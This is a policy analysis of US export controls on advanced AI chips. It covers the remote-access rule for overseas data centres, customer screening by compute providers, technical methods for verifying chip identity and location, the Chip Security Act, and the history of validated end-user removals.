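In October 2008 a company asked whether US export rules covered cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that they did not, because a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user. The rules would apply only to controlled software or technical instructions that the provider sent along with the service.

The company had told BIS that it could not see which application a customer was running. BIS did not ask it to look, and said that a provider need not ask about a customer's nationality either. One licence exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, in person or remotely. BIS also decided that this bar did not apply to a cloud that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which one a user had reached.

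One restriction remained. Americans need a licence for a service, even one that is not an export, if they know it will directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. But a provider that cannot see its customers' work, and does not have to ask where they come from, will rarely know this.

BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which the lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) counts as its third opinion on cloud services. A foreign customer who uses a program on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export of software. This held even for foreign government agencies using certain encryption programs whose export BIS restricts.

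The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that the early opinions made cloud users, rather than providers, responsible for compliance. Users were the hardest party for US officials to reach. This mattered much more after October 2022, when the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI accelerators but left them free to rent the same chips abroad.

### What section 744.24 requires

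BIS closed much of this gap in November 2026 with a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. BIS said it wanted to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Under the section, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The section does not redefine renting as an export.

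The old opinions still partly apply because the control is attached to the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. BIS's summary refers to overseas data centres, so the new control does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre inside the United States, where nobody has exported the chips.

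The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. US export rules count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, so a seller would struggle to claim ignorance if a data centre's only announced customer were a Chinese AI company. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in D:5 countries or Macau. Without that duty, a knowledge test would reward sellers for asking fewer questions, as the arms trade did around 2000.

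No seller can know about a customer who signs up a year after delivery. If a data centre later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to such companies, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. The US can require this because its rules treat a change of end-user or end-use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chips don't move. But the requirement is hard to enforce, because an operator in Bangkok has little to fear from an American court. The main threat is that BIS will stop it from buying more chips.

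BIS counts computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network and run as a unit. Otherwise an operator could stay below the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings. The rule does not combine the computing power a customer rents from unconnected providers, who would not know about each other's contracts anyway.

Data centres that already supplied such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Ninety days may be too short, because chipmakers were waiting months for licences in 2026. Existing providers can also reasonably complain that BIS had told the industry since 2009 that selling computing capacity was outside its rules. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

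Finally, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each visitor sees. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares Chinese retailers and video apps with customers abroad, but somebody has to confirm that the rented chips are running recommender systems.

### How many chips cross the threshold

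The rule defines a significant amount as more than 12,000,000 TPP. The number of chips needed to reach it is:

Chips needed = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip, rounded up

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. NVIDIA's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 36,000.

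| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| A chip at the January 2026 ceiling for sales to China | 21,000 | 572 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 |

If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power use, as assumed earlier, 758 of them would draw about 1.1 megawatts. That is roughly a tenth of a 10-megawatt data centre's capacity, so a mid-sized operator could cross the threshold with a single large Chinese customer.

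A customer just below the line could still do serious work. Suppose that 758 H100s run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed:

758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold the EU's 2024 AI Act used to identify the most capable general-purpose models, would take about 13 months. A developer racing its competitors would find that very slow, but one that isn't in a hurry might accept it.

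TPP is also a flawed measure because it describes how fast chips can work, not how long a customer keeps them. A company that rents 700 H100s for three years gets 25,200 chip-months of computing and stays below the threshold, while one that rents 2,000 for a single month gets 2,000 chip-months and its provider needs a licence. A limit on each customer's total computing over a year would fit the danger better, although the provider would have to keep a running count.

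It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster describes it as power supplied to "companies" from the listed places, while the Wiley alert describes it as power supplied to "an entity". Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold combined, though each would be well below it individually. BIS could settle this when it answers the public comments.

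### When the owner changes

Selling the company that owns the chips creates the same problem as a change of customer. If a Chinese group buys a data-centre operator in Singapore, the chips stay in the same building, with the same staff and the same legal owner, but that owner now takes orders from a parent that would have needed a licence to buy the chips itself. Customers can be sold too. A start-up that rents 1,000 chips might pass every check in March and have a Chinese parent by June.

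The headquarters test is meant to detect such arrangements by following the chain of ownership to the top. It works best when one company clearly controls another. A firm with several Chinese shareholders, none of them in control, may have no Chinese parent. A firm can also move its headquarters without changing its owners or staff. Someone therefore has to trace ownership through company registers, which vary considerably between countries, and do so again whenever shares are sold.

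In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed parties. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

BIS nearly eliminated the headquarters test for AI chips by accident. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into the section containing the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS shelved the rule four months later, exporters had reason to wonder whether the test still applied. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere bought or received advanced chips during this period, and some argued that US controls did not cover the deals.

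On Friday 29 May 2026, an unsigned paper circulated in Washington claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On Sunday 31 May, BIS issued guidance stating that the requirement had never lapsed. The Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin quote one unnamed industry source's estimate that exporters had sent hundreds of thousands of chips through the gap. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, considers the true number unclear (FDD, 2026). But even 100,000 H100s would be 132 times the threshold that BIS later set for remote access.

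NVIDIA said the guidance matched its own practice of requiring licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, according to Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*. Bloomberg's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (2026) describes a week of argument inside the government over whether the administration had narrowed its restrictions on China further than it intended or had publicly admitted. Bloomberg's reporter, Hawkins, asked whether BIS had issued any other written communication confirming the loophole, and an official replied that the agency was reviewing its records. Those records matter because if BIS told an exporter in writing that it needed no licence, it could hardly punish the exporter for selling without one.

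Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, accused the administration of letting the chips through, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. FDD complained more specifically that the guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had until further notice, and that it gave chipmakers no new duty to check where their orders ended up. Letting operators keep using the chips is defensible, since switching off a data centre would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, but it lets the buyers keep whatever they gained. BIS partly addressed the second complaint in November, with the due diligence it expects of exporters.

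After these changes, the treatment of a Chinese company that wants H200s depends heavily on where and how it gets them:

| What the Chinese company does | Position under US rules |
|---|---|
| Buys chips from the United States for a data centre in China | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| Buys chips for a subsidiary outside China | BIS presumes it will refuse, under the same January policy |
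| Rents more than 12,000,000 TPP from another company's data centre abroad | The data centre or its supplier needs a licence, with case-by-case review |
| Rents less than that | No licence under section 744.24 |

The second row is hard to justify on security grounds. US officers have struggled for years to arrange visits in China and would probably find the same machines easier to inspect in Malaysia. BIS may have had commercial reasons, since the January policy was not only about security.

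### Screening the customers

Banks have long had to establish who their clients are and who owns them, which is called "know your customer" (KYC). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed the same requirement for companies that rent out computing power. They wanted the US government to set a threshold high enough to cover only the development of the most advanced models, and to adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

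Egan and Heim also argued that renting can be easier to control than selling. A provider decides how much computing each customer gets and can suspend access at any time, whereas an exporter no longer controls a chip after delivering it.

The United States has adopted parts of this idea in separate rules. The Data Center VEU required applicants to submit customer lists. Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, BIS expects the receiving facility to screen its customers and limit what they do with the chips, including training and running models. Section 744.24 adds a threshold and an expectation of due diligence. But these rules are meant mainly to keep particular countries or banned parties away from the chips. Egan and Heim's scheme would also have alerted the government to a risky project by an American or European customer, which section 744.24 does not cover.

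A provider can learn a lot about a customer without reading its files. It knows how many chips the customer has reserved, for how long, and who pays the bill. It can ask for registration papers and check the owners against sanctions lists. Providers had reason to do this in 2009, when BIS warned them that serving some people and places might require a separate licence from the Treasury. The provider can usually measure how heavily the chips are used and how much data passes between them. Training a large model tends to keep hundreds of chips busy together for weeks, while an app's workload rises in the evening and falls at night.

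The purpose of the work is much harder to discover. Two customers could train almost the same model on satellite photographs, one to forecast harvests and the other to find targets. Someone reading their code might not be able to tell which was which. The provider may not even know who the real user is, because a customer can resell its capacity or run jobs for a client. Such a customer resembles the intermediate consignee in an ordinary export, except that no shipping document names the next recipient.

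The exemption for recommender systems runs into this difficulty. Most of section 744.24 depends on the customer's identity and the amount of computing, which a provider can check, but the exemption depends on what the customer is doing with the chips. A Chinese social media company may need chips for ordinary recommendations and also have a laboratory that develops advanced models, and both can use the same hardware. A provider could ask for a written promise, in effect an end-user certificate for a computing job, and then check whether the pattern of use fits it. This might expose a crude lie, but recommender systems also need training, so many cases would remain in doubt.

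### Cost, privacy and lost business

Providers can object that all this checking is expensive. For customers near the threshold, the cost should be bearable. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, which is an assumption, 758 of them cost:

758 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $13.3 million a year

A $50,000 investigation of the customer's ownership would add less than 0.4 percent. As with trusted status, fixed costs are a heavier burden for small providers. They may also have to ask every customer about its parent company, because otherwise they could not tell whether several small accounts belonged to one group.

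Official estimates of the burden are not much help in judging how much work it takes to check remote users. BIS expected its January 2026 policy to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to complete a form, but it is too little to investigate the remote customers of a Shanghai data centre.

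Privacy is a more serious objection, because a customer's code and training data may be its most valuable secrets, or may include medical records. A foreign company may also dislike having its name on a list that goes to the US government, and privacy law can forbid such disclosure. Supporters of screening can reply that checking identity, ownership and quantity does not require access to anyone's files. This reply works well for the threshold but less well for the recommender exemption, which gives providers a reason to look more closely at what customers run. In doubtful cases, BIS could accept a confidential audit, so that neither the provider nor the government would have to see the code.

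Lost business is the hardest of the three to judge. Chinese customers may leave providers that use American chips, taking their money to competitors and giving Chinese chipmakers more orders. The Next Web reports that US controls are already pushing Chinese developers towards Chinese-designed chips. But a customer gains little by switching to another foreign provider with the same American hardware, since section 744.24 applies to the chips wherever they are. To avoid the rule, it would have to find enough other suitable chips, and if those were plentiful it would have less reason to rent abroad. A provider can also apply for a licence to keep the customer.

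How much business providers lose will therefore depend largely on how BIS handles those applications. If BIS approves rentals for ordinary commercial work, with limits on quantity and a right to cut the customer off, it keeps some of the control that Egan and Heim valued and learns who is using the chips. If it refuses nearly everyone, Chinese developers will have a stronger reason to use domestic or smuggled chips, and providers' records will no longer show what they are doing. But every approval gives a Chinese developer computing power it might otherwise lack, and the developer keeps the finished model even if BIS later withdraws the licence.

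## Checking chips by technical means

Documents can be false, and an inspector's count holds only for the day of the visit. An AI accelerator that sends data about itself could help with both problems, because a server can check a working chip every day and a dummy machine cannot respond. The chip could supply proof of its identity and location, and a record of how heavily it has been used.

| Evidence | Gap it could close | What chips already sold contain | What needs new design |
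|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Dummy or swapped machines | A secret key, in recent NVIDIA chips | Keys that resist a well-equipped laboratory |
| Location | Moves between visits | Enough to answer a timed query, after a software update | Firmware that an owner cannot tamper with |
| Use | Work the operator did not declare | Readings of power and activity | Loggers that an owner cannot alter |

### Proof of identity

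Anyone can copy a serial-number sticker. A secret cryptographic key, different in each chip, allows a better test:

1. A server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

In attestation, a chip must answer a number that is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer is useless. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and attestation by a powered-on chip as confirmation. Attestation would expose non-working replicas like those prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case.

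NVIDIA already sells chips that support attestation. Data-centre operators install its Fleet Intelligence software on their servers, where it collects signed measurements from each chip and sends them to an NVIDIA service. The service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. But NVIDIA supports attestation only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software monitors chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but doesn't attest them. The H200 is the chip that BIS considers for sale to China case by case. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated location checks based on attestation with H100s, so the limit seems to lie in the service and not in the hardware.

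Someone with the chip in a specialised laboratory might also extract the stored key and let a decoy answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that NVIDIA did not design its protections to withstand advanced attacks of this kind. They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the processing units on a chip race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they do so. The order varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints before sale, and a server would later have the chip run the program again.

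Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s, with 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised that to 100 percent. The result is promising, but the test was very small. If the single-run accuracy held for a fleet of 100,000 chips, checking each chip once would misidentify about 1,200 of them, and a larger fleet would probably also contain more chips with similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays recognizable after shipping and temperature changes, or that nobody could simulate one.

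The slower solution is to build chips with stronger physical protection around the key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for such hardware, argues that this would also make location checks much more trustworthy, because they depend on knowing which chip is responding.

### Proof of location

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed accurate detection of a chip's location as an unsolved problem. The method that has attracted the most interest since then is timing the chip's reply to a message. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged this method the most promising.

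A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so:

Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a reply takes 1 millisecond, the chip is within about 100 km of the server. This distance is an upper limit, because indirect cables, busy networks and the time needed to sign the reply make a chip look farther away than it is and cannot make it look closer.

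Suppose a chip should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 400 km from the server, so it can't be in Guangzhou, which is about 2,500 km away and would need at least 25 milliseconds. It could be in Singapore, which is also within 400 km. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit grows to 3,000 km and the measurement no longer rules out southern China, but the delay may only be due to a bad connection. A fast reply can therefore clear an operator, while a slow one is only a reason to check again. Using several servers narrows down the area, because the chip must be within the distance limit of each one.

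Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the estimate from another outlet. By the formula, that requires a round trip of about 0.3 milliseconds, so the server has to be close by. An accuracy of 32 km is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell one data centre from a neighbouring one.

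Combining the timing with fingerprints would be difficult. If a fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds to compute and that time varies by 1 percent, the timing is uncertain by 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that an inconsistent running time could hide the fact that a chip has been moved. A server could use the key for the timed reply and the fingerprint as a separate identity check, but the timed reply would still depend on the key.

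Avellar and Grunewald estimate that timed replies would cost under $1 million for the chip's firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that governments and companies could introduce in about a year, whereas the earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate of two to four years. It also expresses doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is secure enough, so a robust version of the method may have to wait for newer chips.

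Determined, well-funded owners could interfere with the network or try to compromise a server. To counter this, Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register that ties each chip to a site, and more servers near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

The register is also needed because a chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. The method therefore cannot track chips in transit, and officials will learn that a chip has gone missing only if they know that it should have replied by now. A register would also allow a simple physical test, which Avellar and Grunewald suggest as an alternative to on-site inspections. BIS would pick a serial number at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If the chip did not arrive in time, BIS would investigate.

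A chip will often stop responding to the server for an innocent reason. In one fleet of 1,056 NVIDIA chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would fail each year. BIS could not visit every site where a chip had failed at its present rate of end-use checks, so operators would have to log replacements as they made them.

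### NVIDIA's own software

In December 2025 NVIDIA presented its fleet software as an optional service for keeping chips working properly and in use. By November 2026 the company was treating it as an export-control measure, and on 30 November it said that it would require the software, called Fleet Intelligence, at "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its records support BIS audits.

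The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA's technical description of the service does not state how accurate these estimates are, so the closest available figure is the 20-mile estimate for the general method. According to Voltgrid News, the announcement gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for operators that refuse. It also did not give NVIDIA's total chip sales, so 100,000 may be a small share.

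The requirement influences companies that want to keep buying from NVIDIA, but not sham companies set up for one deal. It also covers only neoclouds, not buyers such as manufacturers or banks that buy chips for their own use.

### Records of use

Fleet Intelligence also collects readings of power, temperature, memory traffic and the share of time each chip is busy. An exporting state could compare these with the buyer's stated use. If an operator declared that it needed 5,000 chips for a hospital's image archive, and all of them ran at full load for three months, officials would have good reason to ask what the chips were being used for.

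But the operator runs the software that produces these records. For checks between states that distrust each other, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes off-chip instruments that both sides have examined. Network taps would log a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and sensors would measure the chips' power draw. An inspector could then test whether the declared work accounts for what the instruments recorded.

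A simplified example shows how the power test would work. Assume that a chip draws 0.7 kilowatts at work and 0.1 when idle, and that an operator with 1,000 chips declares that half are working:

(500 × 0.7) + (500 × 0.1) = 400 kW

If the sensors show 580 kW, the extra 180 kW is what 300 more chips would draw, since each chip adds 0.6 kW when it starts work. In practice, power use varies with the task, so the inspector would need to know how much the declared work normally uses.

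No operator has a commercial reason to install such equipment, and the taps would handle customers' data. Baker and colleagues also describe sealed servers that resist tampering and enforce agreed rules, but these need new hardware. They expect existing chips to be a challenge, although officials might still establish where many of those chips are and who owns them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip checking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill (Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip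 Sales to China* (2026)). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the text, and the act was close to passing but was not law.

The act demands less technology than its name suggests. US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July 2025, accepts any of several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls its chips
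- timed replies to a landmark server
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce approves

The Commerce Department could therefore comply with the act by ordering more of the inspections it already struggles to carry out. Certification would again give American companies an option their foreign competitors lack.

The wording has also loosened. An August 2025 amendment (US House of Representatives, 2025) called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The committee's March 2026 version calls for reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable", and gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. The objection is sound, since advance notice already weakens ordinary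 end-use checks.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, says that NVIDIA's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Since NVIDIA has decided to require such software, it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for its newest chips. "Untested" is fairer, because the only public evidence is prototypes and the company's own figures.

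### Back doors and customers' trust

NVIDIA's strongest public objection was to kill switches, which shut a chip off remotely, and backdoors, which give hidden access that bypasses its security. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). A remote shut-off would be especially dangerous because an attacker who gained control of it could disable chips that hospitals and banks rely on.

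The fear of a shut-off had some basis, since Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act is narrower. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the 2025 draft prohibits features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and leaves more invasive measures to a later study.

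Proving where a chip is requires only a signed reply, not the ability to switch anything off. NVIDIA's agent is read-only, and the company publishes the agent's code, so customers can check what it collects. This answers the charge of a secret back door, but any new connection still has to be defended against attack. An intruder who broke into a service that gathers data from many operators would learn where their chips are and how heavily they use them.

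China objected before NVIDIA had released any location software. In 2025 its cybersecurity regulator summoned the company for questioning about alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* links the summons to American calls for location checks and reports that NVIDIA strongly denied the allegation. The episode suggests that merely proposing location checks can reduce trust in an exporter. The effect on sales is harder to estimate, since China also wants its own chipmakers to grow.

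Supporters reply that location checks could increase exports. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that backs the act, argues that without these checks BIS must either restrict whole regions, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. It also argues that the trade associations' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" is circular, because nobody can validate a system at that scale before deploying it. Companies may already use similar methods. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its in-house AI chips to guard against theft.

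Better design could also limit what customers reveal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that measures its own distance from the landmarks and reports only that it is in a permitted area. A buyer in Malaysia might accept that more readily than a running record of its sites, but a Chinese buyer that suspects the manufacturer has little reason to trust the chip or its report.

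### The user behind the chip

Even if all of these checks work, they don't identify the customer. BIS could know that a chip is genuine, is within 32 km of its approved address in Johor and has been busy for six weeks, without knowing whether the customer is a local hospital, an American start-up or a company with a Chinese parent. The chip's identity and location would be the same in all three cases, and its power readings might be much the same.

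If records of use show the sustained load typical of training a large model, officials can require the operator to explain who rented the chips. The records would not reveal the model's purpose, which is hard to establish even from a customer's code.

To find the customer, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to each of its clients. They rate this method as new, fairly intrusive and moderately effective. The auditor would examine the provider's accounts but would still have to establish who is behind each name.

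## How trusted status is withdrawn and what withdrawal achieves

The government can end a cloud provider's validated end-user (VEU) status if an audit shows that the provider has served the wrong customers. BIS has removed companies from the VEU program since 2009, but in its published notices it has not attributed any removal to misconduct.

### How the committee removes a company

The End-User Review Committee can remove a company by majority vote. Its procedures, in BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, do not require it to find wrongdoing. BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) compares removal to revoking a licence, since officials check confidential business information against the program's criteria and the public has no say. A company must lose its status if it has changed so much that it no longer meets the criteria. A BIS notice in the Federal Register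 (2011) gives the example of a plant whose products now serve a different end-use.

BIS can remove trusted status quickly. In 2011 it made a removal effective on the day of publication, arguing that a delay could let goods reach a plant that no longer qualified. Suppliers had about two weeks to send goods already at the dock or on their way to port, compared with a month in December 2024.

### Every published removal, by cause

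Federal Register notices record at least 15 removals of companies or individual sites, not counting changes of name.

| Cause | Who lost the status | Removals |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate change, such as a sale or merger | Aviza Technology China and a GE Fanuc site in India (2009); Cension, a SMIC site (by 2011); National Semiconductor and a second SMIC site (2011); GSMC and Hua Hong NEC (2013); SK hynix Wuxi (2023) | 8 |
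| Company request, with no other reason given | SMIC (2016) | 1 |
| Committee decision that the company also requested | AMEC (2024) | 1 |
| No published cause | CSMC and HHGrace (2024) | 2 |
| Change of policy | Samsung, SK hynix and Intel Dalian (2025) | 3 |
| Misconduct | None | 0 |

Most of the corporate changes were routine. National Semiconductor asked to leave the list after a change of ownership. According to BIS's *Addition, Removals, and Revisions to the List of Validated End-Users* (2013), GSMC and Hua Hong NEC merged to form HHGrace, which replaced them. SK hynix Wuxi merged with another SK hynix company that kept its status, and BIS (2023) acknowledged forgetting to delete the old entry a month earlier. An undated BIS summary attributes Cension's removal to a "material change" at SMIC. SMIC started with five approved sites in 2007 and had three left after the removal in November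 2011, so Cension probably lost its status between those dates.

In *Authorization Validated End-User* (2009), BIS suspended Aviza's status eight months after granting it. BIS cited material changes, which it did not describe, and said that Aviza had done nothing prohibited. It did not mention that Aviza's approved warehouse in Beijing shared an address with a firm that had been under US sanctions.

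Intel's chip plant in Dalian stayed on BIS's list of validated end-users after a change of owner. SK hynix agreed to buy the plant in 2020 and took it over before the United States tightened its export controls in October 2022, but the May 2024 list still had it under Intel's name, with no amendment since 2016. BIS may have been content with SK hynix, which was already a validated end-user elsewhere in China. If BIS reviewed the sale, it did not publish the result.

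BIS can also remove goods from a company's list. According to its *Amendment to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations* (2012), BIS removed several items from the list for Boeing's Tianjin plant, formerly BHA, in the normal course of business. They included carbon-fibre materials, the kind of product that had worried the Wisconsin Project in 2008.

The three removals of December 2024 are the hardest to interpret. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) removed CSMC, HHGrace and the toolmaker AMEC from the program and added 140 other entities to the Entity List. The three were not added to that list, so their suppliers could still apply for licences under the usual rules. The Wisconsin Project's main objection had been to the military-linked owner of Hua Hong NEC, HHGrace's predecessor. BIS gave no reason for removing HHGrace, so it is unclear whether the agency had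 come to share that objection.

The table lists no misconduct, possibly because validated end-users behaved well, which is the aim of a program that picks careful companies. Or officials may have found too little to act on, since they rarely inspected and kept the results secret. The notices are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because BIS wrote them and chose what to disclose.

### SMIC: trusted in 2007, blacklisted in 2020

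SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was one of the first five validated end-users and held the status for nine years. In December 2016 BIS removed it at SMIC's request and "not in response to activities of concern". BIS did not explain in its notice why SMIC wanted to leave.

Four years later, in December 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List. It cited China's military-civil fusion policy and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in the Chinese military. SMIC denied any ties to the military. In December 2024 BIS tightened the terms and now presumes it will refuse most licences for SMIC. It also listed a SMIC research company in Shanghai, saying the company had acquired or tried to acquire American tools or components that might help blacklisted factories make advanced chips.

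The public evidence doesn't show that the committee chose badly in 2007. Commerce did not say that SMIC had diverted anything it received as a validated end-user, or that the alleged military ties went back to 2007. SMIC may have changed after it left the program, or the vetting may have missed something.

The SMIC case shows that a company can leave the program before officials have any reason to expel it. By 2020 SMIC had no status for BIS to revoke, but it still had whatever equipment it had received without individual licences. BIS could reduce this risk by taking an inventory of a company's controlled equipment when it leaves, so that later investigators have a record to check against.

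### Samsung, SK hynix and the "loophole"

Samsung and SK hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China. SK hynix's Chinese companies joined the VEU program in 2010, and Samsung's plant in Xi'an followed in 2013. When the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, it waived the new rules for foreign-owned plants.

In October 2023 BIS made the arrangement more durable by widening the two companies' VEU status. SK hynix's 2012 list had covered six groups of chip-making equipment. After the change, both companies could receive any item subject to US export rules that they needed to make their main type of memory chip, except extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest patterns on chips. The Intel entry for Dalian did not change.

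In return, the companies had to meet security requirements and disclose certain information to the US government (Hawkins and Lee, 2025, *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies*).

The Trump administration ended the arrangement less than two years later. BIS called the VEU program a "Biden-era loophole" in its press release of 29 August, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). The agency gave former participants 120 days from the rule's publication to obtain licences, and their status ended on 31 December 2025. BIS said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing plants, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

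"Loophole" is a poor description. The program dates from the Bush administration, and BIS had deliberately widened the Korean companies' status and published the terms. BIS argued more convincingly that no American-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege, so the status put US companies at a disadvantage. There was also a security case for the change, because the companies could install almost any American equipment in China without an official examining the order first.

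But there is no accusation in the press release or the BIS rule that Samsung, SK hynix or Intel broke a promise. BIS also kept the program. Four of the ten validated end-users in China on the May 2024 list remain after later removals. They are the local operations of the American companies AMD, Applied Materials, Boeing and Lam Research.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, lost its status for a plant in Nanjing on the same date. Hawkins and Lee report that BIS had never published this approval in the Federal Register, so there was no entry to delete. TSMC had disclosed the status in its annual report. The table above may therefore be incomplete, and the lack of any published approval for a data centre is weaker evidence that none has been granted.

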